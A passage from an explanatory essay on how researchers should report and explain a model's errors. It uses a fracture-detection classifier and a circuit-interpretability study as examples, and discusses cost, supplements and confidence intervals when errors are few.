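The report ends with what the team couldn't explain. The cast accounts for 21 of the 50 false alarms. In five films without casts, the radiologists found a fracture that was missing from the original label, so the classifier had been right. The other 24 false alarms remain unexplained. Of the 50 missed fractures, 28 were hairline breaks, compared with nine of the 50 detected ones. The classifier may therefore be poor at detecting faint fractures, but the team hasn't tested this. They have no explanation for the other 22 misses.

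The saliency maps added little here because the radiologists could see the casts without them. They might have been more useful for a feature that people overlook, such as padding at the edge of an image.

### Cost, space and rare errors

One objection to such reports is that they take too much work. At three minutes per film, each radiologist in the example would need ten hours to describe the 200 films. That is little time for a product that hospitals will use on thousands of patients, but it could be a burden for a student project. Explaining errors also takes much more work than counting them. Zhang and colleagues could calculate error agreement by comparing answers, but they had to search thousands of possible additions to the circuit to recover the missing errors. It would be reasonable to require every study to count its errors and report how many it examined, and to accept "unexplained"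 as a finding.

Lack of space is a weaker objection, because authors can put the details in an online supplement, as with the hip fracture audit. Readers may never open the supplement, so the main text should at least state, in a sentence or two, how many errors there were, how many the authors examined and how many they could explain.

The hardest problem is that an accurate model may make too few errors to study. Zhang and colleagues left out two tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other. If a circuit reproduces three of five errors, the 95% confidence interval for its error agreement is about 15% to 95%. If it reproduced the same share of the 884 errors on the name task, the interval would be 57% to 63%.

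On the name task, researchers could generate as many prompts as they needed. To save work, they tested the circuits on all the errors but only 10,000 of the right answers, then weighted the results to correct for the imbalance. A hospital has a limited number of patients, but it can deliberately collect difficult cases or test the model elsewhere. The hip fracture network, for example, missed a much larger share of fractures at Stanford than in its original test. A collection of difficult cases provides more errors to study, but it doesn't show how often the model errs in ordinary use.

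If the model makes only a few errors, authors can describe each one and avoid general claims. If it makes none, error agreement is undefined, and authors should say so instead of treating the circuit as having passed. A model that makes no errors on 300 films could still have a true error rate of up to about 1%. It could also be relying on a shortcut. The drain rule, for example, would get a perfect score if every collapsed lung had a drain and no healthy lung did.
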